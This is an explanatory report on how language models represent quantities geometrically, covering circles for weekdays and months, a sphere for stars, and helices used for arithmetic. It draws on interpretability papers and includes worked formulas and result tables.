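# Describing circles, helices and other geometric representations in language models

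## What does it mean for a model to represent something on a circle or a curve?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text by computing long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent. They have mostly looked for single concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or the sentiment of a film review, and given each a short English label. They have also found representations that form shapes. In several models, the seven days of the week lie around a ring, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday, and other quantities lie along helices or winding curves.

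The days on such a ring are in order, with Monday nearer to Tuesday than to Thursday, and seven steps from any day lead back to it. The label "day of the week" is correct, but a reader couldn't recover this structure from it, because it would fit seven randomly scattered points just as well. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a note from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the weekday circle as an example and acknowledges that researchers don't yet have good concepts for discussing this kind of structure.

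### Directions and strengths

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, that passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Each part adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Işık (2026), in the lecture slides *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, gives the name Michael Jordan as an example. The first half of the MLP detects whether features for "Michael" and "Jordan" are present. If they are, the second half adds a vector for "plays basketball" to the residual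 stream, and the sum goes on to the next layer.

A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers can describe activations geometrically. On the simplest account, each concept, or feature, has its own direction in that space, and how far an activation extends along that direction gives the feature's strength. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the directions to thousands of sliders that the model resets for each input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes an activation as the sum s₁W₁ + s₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's fixed direction and each s is that feature's strength. This account is called the linear representation hypothesis. A related idea, superposition, explains how a model can hold more features than it has dimensions. The directions are almost perpendicular, and only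 a few features are active at once.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. It traces the phrase's first appearance to 1976, when psychologists used it for the idea that people store numerical samples along an imaginary number line. The survey separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. A single counterexample disproves the strong form, and the survey lists several, including the weekday circle. The weak form is so loose that Lee and colleagues doubt whether it should be called a hypothesis. Even the features that do fit it tend to fit only roughly. Directions can drift from layer to layer and strengths can saturate, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

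The hypothesis can refer to either of two claims, and a circle contradicts only the first. The first claim is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and a stronger feature is the same vector made longer. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes, Chris Olah admitted that the definition in *Toy Models* had conflated the two. Olah thinks the second claim matters far more, because without it most work in the field would have to start again.

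Whether a representation looks linear also depends on which concept researchers test for. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a small model trained on games of Othello, in which linear probes (simple models that estimate a quantity from the activations with a weighted sum) could tell black stones from white only 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers tested for "my stone" and "your stone" instead. The representation was linear, but it encoded whose stone it was rather than the stone's color.

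This report often refers to two tools. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. For an activation x, it computes strengths z = ReLU(Ex), where E is a learned matrix and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then rebuilds x as Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary. Training minimizes the error ‖x − Dz‖² plus a penalty for every non-zero entry of z. Researchers treat each column of D as a feature, and its activation is a single number, the matching entry of z. A feature's label is usually a short phrase written by another language model, the explainer, based on passages where the feature was active. The second tool, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction in which a set of activations is most spread out, then the most spread-out direction perpendicular to the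 first, and so on. Most published pictures of circles plot activations along two of these directions.

### A formula for curves

The points that stand for one quantity can be written as

x = m + V g(t)

Here t is the coordinate, the value of the quantity being represented, such as an angle, a year or a character count. The function g defines the shape by mapping t to a short list of k numbers. V is a matrix with k perpendicular columns of length one, which place the shape in the d-dimensional activation space, and m is a fixed offset. As t varies, x traces out the representation manifold. An ordinary direction is the case where g(t) = t, with t restricted to positive values, and V has one column.

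Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, requires such a map to send different values to different points and nearby values to nearby points. A real activation also carries everything else the model has stored about the token, so the full equation has more terms on the right. Treating the activation as a sum of these terms is an assumption, and it leaves m partly arbitrary because moving a constant from one term to another doesn't change the sum.

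The number of coordinates a shape needs can differ from k, the number of dimensions of space it needs. A circle needs one coordinate but two dimensions, and a helix needs one coordinate but three dimensions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps count of the characters in a line of text. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Capturing 95% of the variance took six components, although the count is a single whole number. Yet a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, and someone who saw only that result could have reported that the counts lie on a straight line. A linear probe succeeds whenever some direction rises steadily with t, and a helix also has such a direction, along its axis.

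A model might bend a line through six dimensions so that later layers can pick out particular values along it. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) starts from the fact that linear operations carry much of the information from layer to layer. A linear readout of the formula above gives a constant plus a weighted sum of the components of g(t). If g(t) = t, the readout can only rise or fall in a straight line. Add a second component, so that g(t) = (t, t²), and the readout can also form −t² + 2ct, which is highest exactly at t = c. With this one extra dimension, the next layer can respond to values near any given c. Gurnee and colleagues similarly argue that the model uses a curve in a space of intermediate size because giving each of N counts its own perpendicular dimension would be wasteful and a single dimension would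 not be expressive enough.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

The weekday circle is small enough to write out in full. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and put day d at the angle 2πd/7, so that

g(d) = (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, use the same expression as the target for their weekday probes. The coordinates are:

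| Day | d | Angle | First axis (cosine) | Second axis (sine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | 0.623 | 0.782 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | −0.223 | 0.975 |
| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | −0.901 | 0.434 |
| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | −0.901 | −0.434 |
| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | −0.223 | −0.975 |
| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | 0.623 | −0.782 |

Suppose a researcher has found only the first axis. Tuesday and Sunday have the same value on it, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday, so only Monday has a value of its own. On the second axis every day has a different value, because seven is odd, but the order is Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday. A researcher could describe either axis accurately and still not recognize the week, because the days appear in their usual order only when both axes are taken together.

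The choice of the two axes is also arbitrary. Rotating them by any angle φ shifts every day's angle by φ and changes all fourteen numbers in the table. The activations don't change, because V g(d) = (V Rᵀ)(R g(d)) for any rotation matrix R, so the change in the columns of V cancels the change in the coordinates. Every rotation preserves the relations between days. Neighbours are always 0.87 apart, days two steps apart are 1.56 apart, and days three steps apart are 1.95 apart. Whether the week runs clockwise or anticlockwise on the page depends on how somebody drew the plot. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

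This freedom to choose axes affects how people label them. Modell fitted a curve to Llama 2-7b's activations for songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020, then rotated the first five components with Varimax, a standard method for finding axes on which most values are close to zero. The rotated components roughly separated the decades. Someone labelling them might well call one "the 1970s", while someone labelling the original components would describe the same curve differently.

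A circle also allows readouts that a line does not. For example, Sunday and Monday both score 0.90 on the direction halfway between them, Saturday and Tuesday score 0.22, and the other days score below zero, so a single threshold can select only Sunday and Monday. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, those two days are at opposite ends, so any single threshold that selects both also selects every day between them.

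Real activations are less tidy than the table. They vary in strength as well as in coordinate, since a passage can be more or less about a weekday, whichever weekday it is. If a stronger feature is a longer vector, as Olah requires, each point on the ring becomes a ray from the origin. Consistent with this, Engels and colleagues find that the weekday shape is closer to a cone than to a flat circle. A single activation number could give the strength without indicating the day. The ring may also be bent. Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral 7B's weekday and month activations in three dimensions and found that the shapes weave through the third dimension, which a two-dimensional plot hides. Anthropic's notes warn against dismissing such extra variation as noise, because it may be what gives the points their correct distances from one another.

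### When two dimensions make one feature

Any two directions span a plane, and a plot of a plane is no proof that it belongs together. Engels and colleagues therefore set out to define a feature that takes several dimensions and cannot be split. A feature, for them, is a function f that assigns a list of numbers to each input in some subset of all inputs, and is active on that subset. It is reducible if some rotation and shift divide its numbers into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions. In the first, a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Latitude and longitude are the authors' example: they turn up together whenever a text names a place, but knowing one tells you little about the other. The second condition covers mixtures,

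p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) q(a, b)

where δ(b) means that b stays at zero, w is a fraction between 0 and 1, and q describes the remaining cases, which do not overlap with the first kind. The standard example is a code for dog breeds with one axis per breed, in which a poodle has a 1 on the poodle axis and zeros elsewhere. Such axes are never active together. A feature that no rotation and shift can divide in either way is irreducible.

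Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so the authors replace them with two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing a tells you about b, and the minimum runs over all rotations. A value near zero means that some choice of axes makes the two parts independent. For two-dimensional features the authors try 1,000 angles and estimate I on a 40 by 40 grid. The ε-mixture index is

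M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

with the maximum over all directions v and shifts c. In words, it is the largest share of points that fits inside one thin straight band, whose width is set by ε (0.1 in their weekday test) relative to the typical size of v·f + c. A large share suggests that the points are really a lower-dimensional feature plus some others. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high S and a low M.

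We can apply both tests by hand to the seven points in the table if we assume that all days are equally frequent and there is no noise. A first coordinate of 0.623 leaves only Tuesday and Sunday, so the coordinates are far from independent, and even the best rotation leaves about 1.95 bits of mutual information. No straight line passes through more than two corners of a regular heptagon, and a band with ε = 0.1 is too thin to include a third, so M is 2/7, or 29%. If each day instead has its own perpendicular axis, like the dog breeds, six of the seven days are at zero on the Monday axis, and M rises to 86%. Both arrangements can reasonably be labelled "day of the week", but in the second, every pair of days is the same distance apart, so the positions don't put the days in any order.

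Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the definition has limits. It looks only at how the points are distributed, so a shape could pass both tests without the model using it. It measures irreducibility by degree, with no natural cut-off, and the result depends on which texts the researcher feeds in. In an appendix, they consider an alternative test based on intervention, which replaces the part of an activation that lies in some subspace with the same part from another prompt and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. They didn't adopt it because it requires a specific set of prompts, and they wanted a test that could search a model without one. Olah proposes looking for continuity instead, for instance by checking whether midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

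That proposal raises a problem with the word "manifold", which in strict mathematical use means a smooth, continuous object. Seven separate points are not continuous, and the researcher supplies the circle through them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in a footnote to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, calling the word "partly convention" and "partly hope". In practice, they use it to mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which representations appear to lie. They adopt the strict definition as a working assumption and leave open whether real activations satisfy it.

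## What shows that models arrange weekdays, months and stars in geometric shapes?

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle without searching for weekdays or any other specific concept. They reasoned that an SAE would break up a circle in a recognizable way. Two dictionary directions could span the circle's plane, but nearly every point would then need both to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE with enough directions available is more likely to learn many spread around the circle and use a few at a time. Neighbouring directions are similar, so a clustering algorithm should collect them into one cluster.

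They first tried this on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. They sorted about 25,000 SAE features from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters by the angles between their directions. For each cluster, they rebuilt the model's activations from that cluster's features alone, which removes most of the other information the model has stored about a token, and plotted the results along pairs of principal components. They looked through roughly 500 clusters by hand and found three that showed values in order around a circle: the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century.

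The paper also scored every cluster with its separability index (S) and ε-mixture index (M). Ranked by the product of S and 1 − M, the weekdays came 9th out of 1,000, the years 15th and the months 28th. A different way of combining the two scores moved the months down to 105th. The indices can therefore shorten a search, but somebody still has to look at the plots, and the paper leaves open whether some of the other high-scoring clusters have interpretations that were missed.

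Mistral 7B gave a similar result. The researchers trained SAEs with 65,536 features each, obtained about 2,700 clusters at layer 8 and inspected about 2,000 of them. They again found the weekday and month circles, this time with "winter" between December and January on the month circle, but no other shape that was clearly irreducible.

### Moving a day around the circle

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Seven starting days and seven durations give 49 weekday prompts, and twelve starting months and twelve durations give 144 month prompts. The last row of the table shows the expected average score from guessing randomly among the valid answers.

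| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing on sums with weekdays and months. Llama and Mistral do well on months and moderately well on weekdays, but both fail when the same kind of sum is written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

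The paper's appendix lists each mistake. Thirteen of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers are exactly one day early, and 17 of its 19 wrong month answers are one month early. A model that stores days in order might well make near misses like these, but so might one that miscounts. By contrast, 18 of Llama's 20 wrong weekday answers are Tuesday or Thursday, whatever the question.

Better evidence comes from patching, which means replacing part of an activation. Researchers took the activations on the token for the starting day, reduced them to their top five principal components and fitted a linear probe from these to the day's point on a circle. They then ran a prompt about one day, say Monday, and moved the activation to the point for another, say Thursday. They set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all prompts. The calculation used only the label "Thursday", not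 an activation from a prompt about Thursday. If the model uses the position on the circle to identify the day, "two days from Monday" should now produce Saturday instead of Wednesday.

There were 294 such interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months at each layer, and three controls:

- replacing the whole activation with the one from a prompt about the new day, which gives a rough upper limit on the effect
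- replacing only the top five components and leaving the rest alone
- replacing the whole activation with the average, which removes the day altogether.

In the early layers of both models, moving the point on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, and usually more than replacing the five components. The effect dropped off at layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token of the prompt.

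The researchers measured the effect in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. They subtracted the new answer's logit from the original answer's, so a negative number means the new answer is ahead. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average for weekdays was −2.58, which makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the original. They also tried the plane from the SAE cluster, which they had found without using these prompts, and got −2.01. When they applied both layer 8 probes to layer 6 without refitting them, the probe fitted directly to the prompts stopped working (0.029), while the SAE version still gave −2.32. The SAE results make it less likely that the circle is an artefact of fitting a probe to 49 similar sentences.

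The comparison with the five components is not entirely fair, because that control leaves the rest of the activation in place, where it may still carry the original day, while the circle test averages the rest out. With the rest averaged out, the test shows only that the circle is enough to determine which day later layers use as the day in the prompt. An unaltered model may also use other copies of the day. The researchers chose to average to keep any such copies from interfering with the test.

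They also placed the activation at points across a disc with twice the circle's radius and recorded Mistral's top answer at each point. The answers suggest that the model uses the angle to determine the day. These experiments don't show how it combines the day with the duration. It could use rotation or ordinary base-10 addition, for instance.

The answers also form a circle, but it isn't visible in the leading principal components on the final token. A clear circle appeared at layer 25 of Mistral only after regression removed everything that the starting day and the duration could each explain separately.

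### The night sky on a sphere

A position in the night sky needs two coordinates, like a position on a globe. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) report in *Sky sphere representation in language models* that several large models arrange stars and constellations on a sphere. They tested seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2 and two versions of Qwen3. They used the names of 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars, all 88 official constellations and 15 others, such as the Andromeda Galaxy and the Pleiades. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about what lies nearby, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the activation on the last token.

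At each layer, a linear regression predicted each object's true position on a unit sphere in three dimensions from the top eight principal components. Each object was left out of the fit used to predict its position. In six of the seven models, the best layers gave an R² of 0.65 to 0.85 and a median error of 12° to 21°. Random guesses would have a median error of 90°, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so most predictions were roughly one constellation away from the object's true position.

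The paper considers two other maps that might produce the same result. One is a flat chart whose axes are the astronomical equivalents of longitude and latitude. Such a chart has a cut, like the edge of a world map, and puts neighbouring objects on either side of the cut far apart. The paper compares the squared distances between activations with the distances that each coordinate would produce, and finds that the flat chart's longitude contributes nothing. The other is a three-dimensional map that includes each star's distance from Earth. The paper finds no consistent link between that distance and how far a star lies from the centre of the model's sphere, although constellations do lie farther out than stars.

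The sphere depends heavily on the prompts. With general prompts, such as "the temperature of X is", the top eight components contained almost no trace of it. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had also narrowed their prompts to the kind that gave better results. These prompts all stop where the model must name something nearby. Two neighbouring stars therefore call for similar next words, and their activations may be similar for that reason alone. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open whether the sphere's directions correspond to particular output words.

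They didn't intervene on the sphere, so it has no equivalent of the weekday patching experiment. Other results make the sphere's role hard to guess. When asked directly for coordinates, the models that reason before answering placed most stars and other non-constellation objects to within 1°, far more accurately than the sphere does. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, located over 70% of the objects that accurately, but it was the only one of the seven models with hardly any sphere.

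### Circles from word counts

Why would a model that only learns to predict text arrange months in a ring? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the ring from how often words appear near each other. They begin with word embeddings, an older and simpler technique that gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from these counts. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur close together, the relevant quantity is

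Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

This is positive when two words appear together more often than they would by chance. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that the principal components of word embeddings are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, by a factor called its eigenvalue.

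Next comes the symmetry. January appears with February more often than with August, and the authors assume that only the gap between two months matters, so that January and March are related in the same way as June and August. Number the months from 0 to 11 and write the entry for months i and j as C(i − j), counting around the end of the year. Each row of the 12 by 12 table is now the row above it shifted by one place. Multiplying such a table by a wave that repeats k times a year gives back the same wave at a different size:

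Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12), with λₖ = Σₘ C(m) cos(2πkm/12)

The matching sine wave has the same λₖ. The eigenvectors therefore come in cosine and sine pairs, and apart from a constant factor, month i has the coordinates

(√λ₁ cos(2πi/12), √λ₁ sin(2πi/12), √λ₂ cos(4πi/12), √λ₂ sin(4πi/12), …)

The first pair is a circle with the months in order. Whether it dominates depends on C. Karkada and colleagues find that C falls roughly exponentially in Wikipedia as the gap grows, which makes the slowest waves the largest. If, for example, C halves with every extra month, then λ₁ is 1.98, λ₂ is 0.98 and λ₃ is 0.61, and the circle accounts for 44% of the variance among the months. The faster waves add smaller ripples in other dimensions, which may be why the published circles look bent in three dimensions.

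Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve made of waves whose frequencies are not whole numbers. Both predictions matched well the shapes found in embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The theory predicted the absolute size of the shapes less well, because one of its simplifying assumptions (that M has no negative eigenvalues) is false for real text. The curve of years in the Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the wars that those years are not interchangeable with others. "May" doesn't fit the circle of word embeddings because it is also a verb, but it does fit the circle in Gemma, which can use the context to tell the month from the verb.

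The most surprising experiment removed the evidence that the derivation seems to need. The authors set every month-month entry of M to zero, as if months appeared together no more often than chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the altered table. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The authors' explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ and that its frequency at time t is P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

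P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. The symmetry now follows from the seasons and no longer has to be assumed. With thousands of seasonal words, deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months barely changes the leading eigenvectors. In a small version of the test, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

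### Distances along a curve

The symmetry argument assumes that all values are equivalent, so they should be evenly spaced. To check the spacing, Modell and colleagues scale all activations to length one and assume that, for values a small distance d apart, the cosine similarity of their activations (the cosine of the angle between them) is g(d²), where g decreases from 1. Two vectors of length one with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so nearby values are about √(−2g′(0)) · d apart in activation space. Adding up many small steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance between the values. Modell and colleagues assume these similarities, whereas Karkada and colleagues derive them from text.

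For dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model, distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days apart, using only the first few principal components. The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 were almost perfectly in order, but recent years were farther apart than early ones. Replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, raised the correlation to 0.99. The researchers chose this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so it still needs testing on other models. The uneven spacing is still a clear departure from the symmetry, and describing the years only as an ordered curve would leave it out.

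### Shapes from text and shapes from a task

Word embeddings are far simpler than a transformer, and the theory doesn't explain why a network that could place months far apart would keep them close together. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features were mostly independent, so any overlap between two directions was interference and the network spread the directions out. They saw some correlated features merge, but said a full theory of such cases was far off. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used real text to study correlated features in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They turned passages of Wikipedia into lists of 10,000 zeros and ones recording which words were present, and trained a small network to compress each list into fewer numbers and then rebuild it.

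With 1,000 numbers available, the vectors for the months formed a circle, and "Christmas" pointed in the same direction as "December". This overlap helps the network rebuild "Christmas" when both words are in a passage. When a passage names all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. Sharing directions also reduces the sum of the squared weights, from about d when d words are stored separately to about m in a shared space of m dimensions.

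The circle disappeared as the network was given more dimensions, because the month vectors became perpendicular to one another. The first ten Roman numerals kept an ordered shape up to a higher number of dimensions. Clusters of related words also faded as the network grew, but adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, brought them back. The statistics of text therefore make a circle possible, but whether a network forms one also depends on how tightly its dimensions and weights are limited.

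Training on a task can produce similar shapes even when no two items appear together in the data more often than any others. Under these conditions, Prieto and colleagues trained one network on modular addition, and it arranged its numbers in circles. They trained another to determine whether one American city lies, for instance, north-west of another, and it arranged its cities in a map. Both networks need the coordinates in these shapes to calculate their answers. When the researchers kept only the dimensions holding the coordinates and replaced the others (over 90% of the total) with averages, accuracy fell from 98% to 93% on the map task and from 100% to 94% on addition. Removing the coordinates instead reduced accuracy to 22% and 3%, respectively.

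Word embeddings, GPT-2 and Mistral all arrange the months in a circle, but neither the circle's appearance in a plot nor its origin shows whether a model uses it. Word embeddings have no later layers that could calculate with the circle. GPT-2 can't add months, though it may use its circle for something else. Mistral's circle could have come from the same text statistics as the other two, but patching experiments show that its later layers respond to it.

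## How can a helix of numbers be used to add?

The patching experiments on weekdays did not show how a model combines a position on a circle with the number of days to add. Researchers know more about this step in ordinary arithmetic, which they first studied in networks small enough to analyze completely.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 becomes 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and at first only memorized them. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

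The trained network placed each number a on several circles, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is the number of times the numbers wrap around the circle. Each pair of coordinates is called a Fourier feature, after the Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves and gives the size of each. This network relied on five of them, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

To add two numbers on a circle, the network has to add their angles. It stores cosines and sines rather than angles, so it needs the identities

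cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights then give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder. On a single circle, the two closest wrong answers would score 0.998 times as much as the right one. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from all five circles, since a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one on one circle usually scores much lower on another.

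Scores of this form accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, but removing every frequency except those five reduced its error by 70%.

### Two algorithms on the same circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock algorithm and showed that a network can have the circles without using the algorithm. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, whose weights don't depend on what the tokens are. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, but only the one with ordinary attention used the Clock algorithm.

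The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Attention can do this, but a network without it has only ReLU units, which can easily produce absolute values but not products. The network with constant attention used what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the point halfway between the two numbers:

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

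Here E_a and E_b are the numbers' points on the circle. Their midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices of the disc, and the network computes which pair contains the midpoint. This method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, because the midpoint is then at the centre. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though their sums differ.

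This weakness lets us tell the two algorithms apart. In the Clock, the score is cos(w(a + b − c)), and the Pizza multiplies that score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula 75%. The network's accuracy rose from 33% of pairs with one circle to 91% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

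According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer MLPs learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers learn far fewer.

Researchers can also miss a circle by putting the numbers in the wrong order. Earlier analyses of networks trained to multiply modulo a prime had found waves of every frequency and no clear method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the ordering. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and multiplying powers means adding exponents, as in 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵. With the numbers ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies remained, and the paper's one-layer transformer was found to be adding exponents on a clock.

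### From circles to a helix

These small networks learned only modular arithmetic. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues looked for the same features in GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer language model they had trained further on sums of numbers up to 260. When the prompt was "Put together 15 and 93", some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, and others raised those of all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. Slow waves gave the approximate size of the answer, and fast waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 gave remainders. When the same network was trained on sums without first learning from text, it used only slow waves and was less accurate. Giving it the number embeddings from a pretrained model raised its accuracy to 100%.

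Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without training them further. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the activation for a number a as

helix(a) = C B(a)

B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ))

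The T's are periods, and C is a fitted matrix that places the shape in activation space. With a single period, B(a) consists of a line and a circle. As a increases, the point moves around the circle and along the line together, tracing a helix. If the period is 10, then 7, 17 and 27 lie directly above one another on successive turns of the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark use four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100), so four circles share one line, and they call this shape a generalized helix. It has nine components, although the sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number.

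Kantamneni and Tegmark took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from a Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations. They also included a period of 100, partly because the wave with that period was large and partly because people count in tens. The peak at 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361, so the transform alone is weak evidence for a period of 2.

They tested the formula by patching. They ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, replaced the activation on that number's token with the fitted value for *a*, and measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer for *a*. The table gives the increase at the best layer for the helix and four alternatives.

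| Task | Helix | Nine principal components | Circles without the line | Whole activation | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 8.34 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 7.45 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 5.48 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 7.86 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 6.70 | 2.98 |

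For addition, the helix does better than nine principal components of the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. The line adds little to the circles, even though it makes the shape a helix. For division, multiplication and the equation, the principal components do better, which suggests that the activations contain information about numbers that the formula omits.

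A model could add by moving along the line alone, but this was inaccurate when Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it with GPT-J. They fitted a line to the model's number activations with an R² of 0.997 and added positions along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. A tiny error along the line can turn 62 into 61, whereas the circle with period 2 puts those numbers on opposite sides.

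### Working out 27 + 35

On a circle with period T, adding one to a number moves it 360°/T around the circle. With period 10, each step is 36°, so 27 is at 972°, which is the same position as 252°, and 35 is at 1260°, which is the same as 180°. These two positions add up to 432°, which is the same as 72°, or two steps, so 27 + 35 ends in 2. With period 100, each step is 3.6°, and the angles for 27 and 35 add up to 97.2° + 126° = 223.2°, which is the position of 62.

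| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 35 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | the answer is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | the remainder after division by 5 is 2 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | the last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | the last two digits are 62 |

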